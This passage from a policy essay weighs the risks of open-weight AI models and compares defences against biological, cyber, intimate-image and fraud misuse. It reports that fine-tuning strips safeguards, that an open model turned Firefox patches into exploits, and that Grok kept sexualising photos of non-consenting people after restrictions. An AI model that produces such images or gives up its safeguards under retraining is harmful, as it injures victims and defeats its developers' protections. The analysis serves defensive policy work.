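The models trained on filtered data did much worse than the unfiltered models on questions about the filtered topics, but equally well on unrelated tests. They still did poorly on those topics when researchers tried to teach them the missing material through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text. Safeguards added after training failed after less than a tenth as much further training.

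These results are the best available for open-weight models, but they have several limits:

- **Scale.** The researchers stopped training once the models reached 50% on a multiple-choice biology test where guessing gives 25%. A far more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from the biology it still has.
- **Proxies.** The test asks about harmless knowledge that stands in for the dangerous kind.
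- **Documents.** The models could still use dangerous information that someone put in front of them, for example through a search tool. No defence in the study withstood an attack that combined such documents with retraining.
- **Well-funded attackers.** The 300 million tokens are less than a thousandth of the original training text, so the test tells us more about amateurs than about states.

Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that designers of tamper-resistant safeguards often report thousands or tens of thousands of steps of resistance, while outside testers find only several hundred. *TamperBench* focused on refusals and did not settle whether filtering does better. The figure of 10,000 deserves some caution until outsiders have attacked filtered models as hard as they have attacked refusals.

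Filtering probably suits biology better than computer security. A model can be useful to most people even if it lacks information on how to make a virus spread more easily, but repairing a software flaw takes largely the same knowledge as exploiting it. In biology, a developer could publish a filtered model and host an unfiltered one for vetted scientists, who would lose little.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

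In early December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models overall. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the lag by taking the open model's score on an index and finding when a publicly available closed model first reached it. The lag was 64 days when the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, came out on 4 November. It then grew by a day every day, reaching 93 days on 3 December, because nobody released a better open-weight model. The measured lag therefore depends partly on the date of measurement.

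The lag is longer in computer security. In October 2026, Barry put it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, using an index from the research group Epoch AI. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on that index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mantell and Stewart (2026) warn in *The Epoch Brief* that some of the scores come from only a few tests. AISI has its own tests, including simulated company networks that a model has to break into, and reports its latest results in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

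| Source | What it compares | Open-weight model | Closed model at the same level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Overall ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.1 | 93 days |
| Raschka | Overall ability, best US open model | Amazon Ergo | Claude Fable 5 | 177 days |
| Barry | Computer security | GLM-5.3 | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6–7 months |
| AISI | Short security tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
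| AISI | Attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| AISI | Attacks on new simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | About 5 months |

AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It thinks the gap has broadly held since July 2026, while the hacking ability of models that anyone can download has risen. The networks in AISI's earlier tests had no active defenders, and those in the December tests had better security. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed the hardest network.

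Published scores may make open models look more capable than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post that draws on 17 benchmarks, found a gap of roughly 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. One likely reason is that developers can train for a test they have seen. Raschka's method has a different limitation, because laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they did not release.

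### What defenders can do with the time

If open-weight models catch up within months, limiting access to a closed model can only delay attackers from getting a capability. That delay can give defenders a head start, which was Anthropic's stated reason for releasing Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. According to Fasano and colleagues, the models Anthropic had wanted to prepare for had arrived by late September. Limiting access was worthwhile only if defenders had used the time to make software safer.

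Suppose 1,000 clinics use the same booking software, and a closed model finds a serious flaw in it. The software company needs two months to write a fix. Each month after that, 30% of the clinics that are still exposed install it. When an open-weight model with the same ability appears, criminals attack every clinic that hasn't installed the fix.

| Months before the open model appears | Clinics still exposed | Clinics protected by the last month |
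|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 3 | 700 | 300 |
| 4 | 490 | 210 |
| 5 | 343 | 147 |
| 6 | 240 | 103 |
| 7 | 168 | 72 |

Each additional month of restriction protects fewer clinics, while the harm from keeping honest users away from the model stays roughly the same. If a month of restriction harms society as much as attacks on 100 clinics, the restriction should last about six months, because a seventh would do more harm than good. The speed of repair matters just as much. If the company takes five months to write the repair instead of two, 700 clinics are still exposed after six months, and much of the restriction has been wasted.

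Publishing a security fix can temporarily increase the risk of attack, because the code change reveals where the flaw was. Lee (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks after the fixes were public but before users received the update. It did this for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, and the attacks needed only one click from the victim. Software companies can reduce this danger by publishing the fix and releasing the update at nearly the same time.

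No single company controls how long the head start lasts, because it ends when another developer publishes a good enough model. A closed developer can at most give defenders access before its own public release.

### Choices before release

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights can still release the model in stages. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, and gave selected security partners access in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary hold with the permanent registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their most capable security models. Kimi K3.1 Pro was released in October, and its weights in November.

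A two-week stage is short, and in the clinic example it would protect about 16% of the clinics still exposed. The stage helps more by letting the developer find problems while it still controls the model, but this is useful only if the developer is prepared to cancel or change the release. It should say beforehand which test results would make it do so, because customers and competitors will be waiting by the end of the two weeks.

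A developer can also publish a smaller version of a model and keep the largest one hosted. In 2019, OpenAI published smaller versions of GPT-2 first and withheld the largest until November. A smaller model meets the needs of students and most companies while being less useful to an attacker. But outside researchers can't examine the weights of the largest model, the one they most need to understand.

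Before publishing any model, a developer should test it in the state an attacker would put it in. Hossain and colleagues say that safety tests often cover only the original model, which makes safeguards look stronger than they are. For a more realistic test, the developer would remove the model's refusals in-house, add search tools and specialist documents, and then measure what people can achieve with it. The developer should also leave a margin for later progress. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) point out in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that people who modify a model can increase its capabilities as well as weaken its safeguards, and that the original developer can't foresee every change. If the weights are published, the first test has to be right for as long as anyone uses them, whereas a provider can retest a hosted model when better tools appear and restrict it if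 the results are bad.

Williams and colleagues compare three ways governments could deal with modified models: regulating those who modify them, requiring the original developers to reduce the risk from modifications, or relying on existing liability law and voluntary guidance. They recommend guidance now, duties on original developers whenever governments regulate those developers at all, and targeted duties on modifiers if serious risks remain. This seems sensible, because there are far too many modifiers to supervise. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, notes that the sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025. He also finds a gap in the European Union's guidelines, which make a modifier responsible as a provider only if the modification is significant. Removing a model's refusals takes so little computing power that it may not count as significant.

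Legal duties on people who modify models won't deter a criminal who alters one at home, but a ban on certain models might. A 2025 British bill proposed an offence covering AI models optimised to produce sexual images of children. Under such a law, police who find such a model on a suspect's computer could act before he shares an image.

### Marginal risk

A decision about releasing a model should depend on its marginal risk, which is the expected harm with the release minus the expected harm without it, given the tools people already have. Tests of what the model can do don't measure this difference on their own. A new open-weight model that writes convincing scam emails adds almost no marginal risk from scam emails, since dozens of others do the same. Anthropic used this reasoning when it objected to the withdrawal of Fable 5 on the grounds that other models could find the same software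 flaw.

To measure marginal risk, researchers can give a task to two groups, one with existing tools and one that also has the new model. If 20% of the first group and 25% of the second succeed, the model adds five percentage points to the success rate. This figure depends on what counts as an existing tool. The same model might add 15 points over a search engine but only one or two over last month's best open-weight model.

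Comparing each new model only with those already available can hide a large cumulative increase in risk. Suppose that novices succeed at a harmful task 10% of the time without AI, and that ten developers publish models that each add five percentage points to the one before. Each developer can truthfully say that its own release makes little difference, yet together they have raised the rate to 60%. Regulators could detect the total increase by also comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in a particular year, though it might be unfair to blame the tenth developer for all of it.

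The benefits of releasing a model's weights, like the risks, should be measured against what is already available. If a similar model is already public, another adds little for honest users. Developers who call the marginal risk small because others have published similar weights shouldn't then claim the full benefits of openness for their own release.

### Stronger checks or a stronger society?

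People who want stronger checks before release argue that a mistake does more harm when the weights are public. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous model does $100 million of harm a year. If a provider hosts the model, notices the danger after three months and withdraws it, the expected harm is 5% of $25 million, or $1.25 million. If the weights are public and defences take five years to catch up, the expected harm is 5% of $500 million, or $25 million. A test that halves the chance of such a mistake is therefore worth up to $12.5 million before an open release and about $0.6 million before a hosted one.

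The assumption of five years is the weak point in this calculation. If somebody else will publish an equally dangerous model in six months, releasing this one adds only half a year of harm, and the expected loss falls to $2.5 million. So the argument is very strong for the first open-weight model to reach a dangerous capability, but it becomes rather weak once several others have reached it.

One country's rules may not bind the developer that first publishes the weights of a model with a given capability. By Raschka's measure, the best American open-weight model was 84 days further behind than the best Chinese one. If the United States had forbidden its companies to publish weights, attackers could still have downloaded the better model.

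The first objection to restricting open weights is about power. Gomes cites research that only 39 countries host public cloud computing regions, that only 30 of those have the chips AI needs, and that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI computing clusters by performance. In practice, most other countries must either adapt an open-weight model or send their data to a foreign company. AISI, though worried about misuse, also lists benefits of open weights: users can keep their data private, some kinds of safety research need the weights, and no provider can change or discontinue the model that users rely on. Fable 5's customers lacked that last protection when they lost the model overnight in June 2026.

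Z.ai adds that good defensive tools shouldn't be limited to a few closed companies, but should also reach open-source maintainers and small security teams, such as those that weren't part of Glasswing. This argument has some merit, although attackers can download the same weights.

Gomes also argues that restrictions drive people to places with less oversight. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of AI chips past American export controls, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited AI tools. This evidence shows that people evade restrictions, but not that restrictions increase harm. An employee who pastes a report into a banned chatbot is not using it for an attack, and smuggled chips are more expensive. Musser gives a better example, a propagandist who switches to an open model when monitoring makes the hosted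 one too expensive to use. But the propagandist can switch only if a suitable open model has already been published, so the example supports checks before the first release as much as it supports openness afterwards.

Gomes wants to put safeguards in the hardware, using chips that can prove what they are running and limit large unapproved jobs. Weights could then circulate freely while some supervision remained. He concedes that older chips, the number of machines to check, and civil liberties all present difficulties. Small models on ordinary computers would probably escape such controls.

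If dangerous capabilities will spread whatever developers do, society has to be able to withstand their misuse. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interprets a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand to mean that they no longer believe anyone can confine strong hacking tools to well-meaning users. He agrees with them. Bernardi and colleagues argue more broadly that controlling which models exist and who gets them becomes less feasible as more developers can build them.

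Resilience includes faster software updates, banks that question odd payments, and chemical suppliers that screen their orders. These defences work against open-weight models, hosted ones, stolen ones and criminals who don't use AI, which helps when nobody knows where the next attack will come from. But they are slow to build. A hospital may need years to replace old equipment that no longer gets updates, and the lag in computer security is about half a year. Those who favour resilience therefore have good reason to want some delay, at least for the models that would help attackers most.

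Plans for defending against misuse after a release also need to specify who pays. A developer that publishes weights gains users and reputation, while hospitals, banks and small firms that had no say in the release pay for new defences. Governments that decide to allow such releases should probably help pay.

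## How should the balance differ between kinds of misuse?

A safeguard that works well against one kind of misuse can be nearly useless against another, so whoever funds defences has to choose between them. Defence against biological and chemical weapons should rely mostly on prevention, since nobody can undo the harm. Banks and platforms can probably do more against fraud than model developers can. Cyberattacks and sexual images of real people fall between these two cases.

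Five tests explain most of the differences:

| Test | Biological or chemical weapons | Cyberattacks | Sexual images of real people | Fraud or propaganda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size and reversibility of harm | Possibly mass deaths; permanent | One firm or a whole hospital network; systems recover, but stolen data stays stolen | Severe for each victim; copies keep circulating | Usually small per victim; banks can return some of the money |
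| Chance of tracing the offender | Uncertain, and little use after an attack | Low for states, better for careless criminals | Often good, since many offenders know the victim | Low across borders, better if the money leaves a trail |
| Telling bad requests from good | Possible for a few topics, hard for ordinary laboratory work | Poor without knowing who has permission | Good if someone uploads a photo and asks for nudity | Poor |
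| Other tools | Many public design tools, but laboratory work is still hard | Open-weight models some months behind | Many apps and open-weight models | Almost any model, or a human writer |
| Chokepoints outside the model | DNA and chemical suppliers | Software updates, backups | Platforms, app stores | Banks, email services, social networks |

In 2023, Anderljung and Hazell examined AI misuse involving toxins, harmful images and spear phishing. They supported some limits on capabilities in all three cases, but expected these limits to be least effective against phishing.

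### Biological and chemical weapons

Besides the toxicity limits described earlier, Anderljung and Hazell wanted companies that host drug-design programs to log who generated what, so that police might be able to step in before an attack. Logging still makes sense, but it now comes rather late. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) cites an assessment of 57 leading AI tools for biology. Of the tools it classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open source, so people can run them without a hosting company that could log their use.

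Leaving dangerous data out of such a tool's training may not protect it for long. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, excluded viruses that infect humans. Other researchers then retrained it on 110 of these viruses, which gave it a modest ability to recognise Covid variants that evade immunity.

General chatbots are a bigger concern than they were in 2023, although the evidence on how much they help novices is mixed. In a randomised trial with 153 participants, models from mid-2025 didn't significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks. But in a 2026 study of tasks done on a computer, novices with a model were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet.

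Help with planning can make an attack more likely to succeed even if the laboratory work remains just as difficult. Suppose a novice has a 10% chance of planning an attack correctly and a 1% chance of then carrying out the laboratory work. If a model raises the first figure to 40% and leaves the second unchanged, the overall chance quadruples, from one in 1,000 to one in 250. The trial also tested models that are well over a year old.

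It's also unclear how many people would try. CTC Sentinel (2026) argues that many feared uses of AI by terrorists remain hypothetical, and that terrorists have historically preferred cheap and reliable tools. Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, reports that Boko Haram already uses AI in combat and daily operations. Both can be right, since a group that uses AI every day may never try to make a pathogen. But a single success could do so much harm that even a small chance of it justifies strict limits, at least on the few capabilities that would help most.

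### Screening DNA orders

A virus designed on a computer is harmless until someone makes its DNA. Many laboratories order DNA from specialist companies. A company that screens its orders first compares each sequence with a database of sequences from dangerous organisms. If it finds a match, a specialist checks what the sequence does and whether the customer has a good reason to want it, such as a vaccine project at a university. The company can then fill the order, refuse it or alert the authorities.

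The Frontier Model Forum describes this screening as a critical chokepoint. The screening has a large advantage over a chatbot's request filter because very few people order parts of a dangerous virus, while many students ask how viruses spread. It also works whether the design came from a hosted model, an open-weight model or a textbook.

But screening can miss dangerous orders. Software that looks for similarity to known threats may not recognise an AI-designed protein that has a different sequence but the same function. In 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that redesigned toxins could get past screening software, and that improved software caught about 97% of those most likely to work. Buyers can also disguise their orders. In a 2023 test, 36 of 38 companies shipped disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus to researchers at MIT. Screening orders also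 doesn't cover what laboratories make on their own synthesis machines.

If companies with 80% of the market screened every order perfectly, they would still stop fewer than 80% of attackers, because attackers could order from the other companies. Legally requiring every supplier to screen would therefore achieve much more than persuading a few more companies to volunteer.

The rules have been much weaker than that. The Frontier Model Forum notes that not all companies screen, because the law doesn't require it. A 2024 US framework directed federally funded researchers to buy from companies that screen, but an executive order in May 2025 instructed officials to revise or replace it. Britain issued voluntary guidance in 2024, and the European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025. A year later, Microsoft was still calling for stronger screening of both customers and sequences.

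DNA screening cannot detect nerve agents because they contain no DNA. The equivalent check for nerve agents is at companies that make or sell chemicals. The Chemical Weapons Convention already restricts many of the ingredients, but Anderljung and Hazell warn that such controls may need updating as AI tools find new toxins.

### Cyberattacks

Security teams and criminals often make the same requests, as in the React example. For instance, a bank that knows of 500 flaws in its software may write attack code to find out which ones an intruder could actually use, and repair those first. The two groups differ in whether they have the system owner's consent and in what they do after breaking in.

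OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* therefore forbids certain acts even for approved users, including stealing data and creating malware. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the company also trained that security model to stay within the scope that researchers set. This helps keep an honest tester's agent off the wrong machine, but a thief can enter the victim's addresses as the scope. Providers could ask customers to prove that they control a system, as companies that issue web certificates already do, for example by having them place a code on its website. This would inconvenience consultants who test hundreds of clients' systems, but it would make the cover story used in the 2025 extortion campaign much harder to maintain.

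The big developers already limit access to their strongest security models, but these limits can't protect defenders for long. Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026) quotes Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, as saying that attackers can do real harm with "capable mid-tier systems". How quickly organisations fix their software may therefore matter more than which model an attacker can use.

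Suppose a software company publishes a fix, and a hospital installs it 30 days later. If attackers need 20 days to turn the fix into a working attack, the hospital is exposed for 10 days. If an AI model lets them do it in one day, the hospital is exposed for 29 days. A restriction that slows the attackers by five days reduces the exposure to 24 days, while installing the fix within a week reduces it to six. Some hospitals can't update that quickly because they first have to check that the new software won't disrupt their medical equipment.

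Besides their head start with the best models, defenders have the advantage of being able to give AI agents direct access to their own code, according to OpenAI's *Defense Factory*. But a hospital that buys its software usually doesn't have the code, so it depends on the supplier to give agents that access.

Anderljung and Hazell cite an argument that with enough effort, defenders could eventually remove every flaw from their software, if flawless code is possible. Even if that's right, old systems will remain exposed to attack for years, so hospitals and other essential services also need backups and practice in working without their computers. Backups can restore a patient database within days but can't make stolen records secret again.

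### The Grok images of January 2026

In late December 2025, the social network X added a button that let users edit other people's pictures with Grok, xAI's chatbot, without the posters' permission. Users could also reply to a woman's photo and ask Grok to put her in a transparent bikini, and Grok posted the result publicly under the original.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. It examined a sample of 20,000 images from a total of 4.6 million. The figure for children is based on about 100 images in that sample, so sampling error alone makes anything from about 19,000 to 28,000 plausible. The 3 million also includes images of people in swimwear and images made from text alone, so it isn't a count of real people undressed without their consent.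 *The New York Times* separately estimated that Grok produced at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days.

On 9 January, X restricted Grok's image tools on the site to paying subscribers. This made users easier to trace, but people could still make images for free in the separate Grok app. The British government called the change insulting to victims. On 14 January, X announced that it would stop all users, including subscribers, from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. It also promised to block users from generating such images where they were illegal.

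These restrictions didn't work well at first. After they were introduced, Reuters reporters tested Grok with photos of themselves and colleagues. It produced sexualised images for 45 of the first 55 prompts, even though the reporters had told it that the subjects didn't consent.

Regulators acted quickly. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok on 10 and 11 January, and restored access within about three weeks, after X promised safeguards. Ofcom, the British regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January under a law that allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. California's attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter on 16 January, and the European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January. French authorities searched X's Paris offices in early February.

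By then, the harm had already happened. At the campaign group's estimated rate, each day's delay added about 270,000 sexualised images. X could have tested its restrictions before it introduced the button, when a delay would have inconvenienced honest users very little.

The episode weakens one of Anderljung and Hazell's conclusions. They expected filters on image prompts to produce more false alarms than correct ones, for example by blocking any mention of "breast stroke". That was reasonable for keyword filters, but a hosted image editor has the original photo, the request and the result, so it can check whether the result undresses a real person. Few honest users need such a picture of someone else, so even an imperfect filter has a good misuse-use tradeoff.

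Filters on the main services won't stop people who use specialised apps or open-weight models. Anderljung and Hazell mention a technique that gives each copy of an image model its own fingerprint, which appears in every picture the copy makes. The fingerprint could help trace a copy that a developer licensed to a named company, but not one that somebody downloaded anonymously.

Platforms can still limit the spread by matching images. A victim's device can calculate a code for the picture, and platforms can compare new uploads with that code without storing the picture. Unlike the hash in signed metadata, this code changes little if someone resizes the picture. Matching works only for images the victim knows about, and it doesn't cover private chats on services that don't take part. Intimate-image laws can punish the offender and force platforms to remove copies, but the victim can't be sure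 that every copy is gone.

### Fraud and propaganda

Anderljung and Hazell argue that email services can do more against spear phishing than filters on requests to AI models can, and this view has held up best. Detecting AI-written text was no substitute. OpenAI's detector, which they cite, recognised 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones, and OpenAI withdrew it in July 2023.

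The bank has a better chance of stopping the fraud because the scammer eventually needs a payment. It can check whether the name on the receiving account matches the name the customer entered and question a large transfer to someone the customer has never paid before. The receiving bank can look for new accounts that collect money from many strangers and immediately send it on.

Suppose the fraudster from the earlier example can expect $5,000 from his 2,000 messages. A model's filter blocks half of them, but another model writes nine-tenths of the blocked messages for him, so he loses 5% of the messages, or about $250. If the banks stop 40% of the payments, he loses $2,000, whichever model he used. These percentages are invented, but the fraudster can switch models much more easily than he can change which banks his victims use.

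Banks need a reason to invest in these checks. The American $50 limit on a cardholder's losses applies to unauthorised charges, and generally doesn't help someone who was tricked into approving a bank transfer. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most victims of such tricks, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving banks share the cost, so both have a reason to stop the payment. The refunds may also make some customers less careful, and banks will delay some honest payments, which can be a serious problem for someone buying a house.

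Propaganda often involves no payment from the victim, so the main place to block it is where it reaches its audience. Anderljung and Hazell suggest that social networks could require identity documents or charge a small fee for accounts. If a network charges $8 per account and closes each fake account after 100 posts, the fee adds 8 cents to the cost of each post. That is more than half of the 14.4 cents that a post costs with an open model in Musser's calculation. If the accounts survive for 10,000 posts, the fee adds less than a tenth of a cent per post. A fee works only if the network also finds fake accounts quickly.

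Identity checks would make fake accounts even more expensive, but they would also endanger dissidents and whistleblowers. Filters that refuse political persuasion would also affect mostly ordinary campaigners. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that AI will sharply cut the cost of persuasive content, with effects that build up gradually. Gradual harm is hard to measure, which is a good reason to prefer account limits and public exposure to broad limits on what a model will write.

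### Where the published proposals agree and differ

OpenAI and Microsoft agree most about cyberattacks. Both signed OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* and want defenders to use the time before strong hacking tools become widely available, which OpenAI calls a "defender's window". OpenAI also wants governments to require developers, hosts, deployers and users to secure the systems they control.

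OpenAI's blueprint and Microsoft's plan differ more in emphasis than in principle. OpenAI's blueprint puts great weight on getting advanced AI to defenders. Microsoft's plan, as listed in *Microsoft warns AI companies can't be trusted to police themselves* (Giella, 2026), begins with legal limits on the most dangerous capabilities, followed by government testing of the most advanced models and customer checks by cloud companies. OpenAI's blueprint, like Microsoft's plan, suits the company's business fairly well, since OpenAI sells security models.

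The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* focuses on cyber, biological and chemical terrorism. It examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to an attack, and makes nine falsifiable predictions. The inclusion of distributors is important for open-weight models, whose users may never go through Microsoft's customer checks. Stephen Casper, who co-wrote the paper, also worked on the experiments that filtered biological threats out of training data. Filtering would complement Microsoft's checks because it still offers some protection after someone downloads a model.

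These plans concentrate on large-scale threats. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) sets capability thresholds for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, among other risks, but has no separate threshold for intimate images or ordinary fraud. Microsoft deals with those elsewhere. Its *Protecting the public from abusive AI-generated content* (2024) calls for an American law against deepfake fraud, and its later advice to British policymakers, as reported by The Decoder, adds lasting provenance marks and updated laws. A fraud law would help prosecutors once they have a suspect, but payment checks can protect victims even if nobody identifies the offender.

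### Measures for each kind of misuse

| Kind of misuse | Place before release | Tracing measures to require | Responses to prepare | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological or chemical weapons | Tests by specialists; filtered training data for open-weight models; strict filters and vetted access for hosted ones; compulsory screening by DNA and chemical suppliers | Logs of high-risk use; suppliers' records of customers and refused orders | Rapid contact between providers, suppliers and police; vaccines, treatments and emergency plans | How much models help with laboratory work, and how many people would try |
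| Cyberattacks | Early access for defenders; filters that depend on permission; proof that a tester controls the target | Logs of prompts and tool calls, compared across requests | Fast updates; immediate suspension of suspicious sessions; warnings to victims; tested backups | Whether defenders can repair flaws before open-weight models can exploit them |
| Sexual images of real people | Blocks on undressing real people, tested before an image tool goes public; no sexual images in the training data of general open-weight models | Account records; image watermarks and signed metadata | Removal within 48 hours; matching of copies; prosecution; action against specialised apps and sites | How much abuse moves to private apps and open-weight models |
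| Fraud or propaganda | Light filters for clear cases; limits on mass use; checks on payments and new social media accounts | Account logs; watermarks for investigating whole campaigns; bank records | Payment holds and refunds; removal of linked accounts; public exposure of propaganda | How much AI adds to the harm, and how quickly offenders adapt to bank and platform checks |
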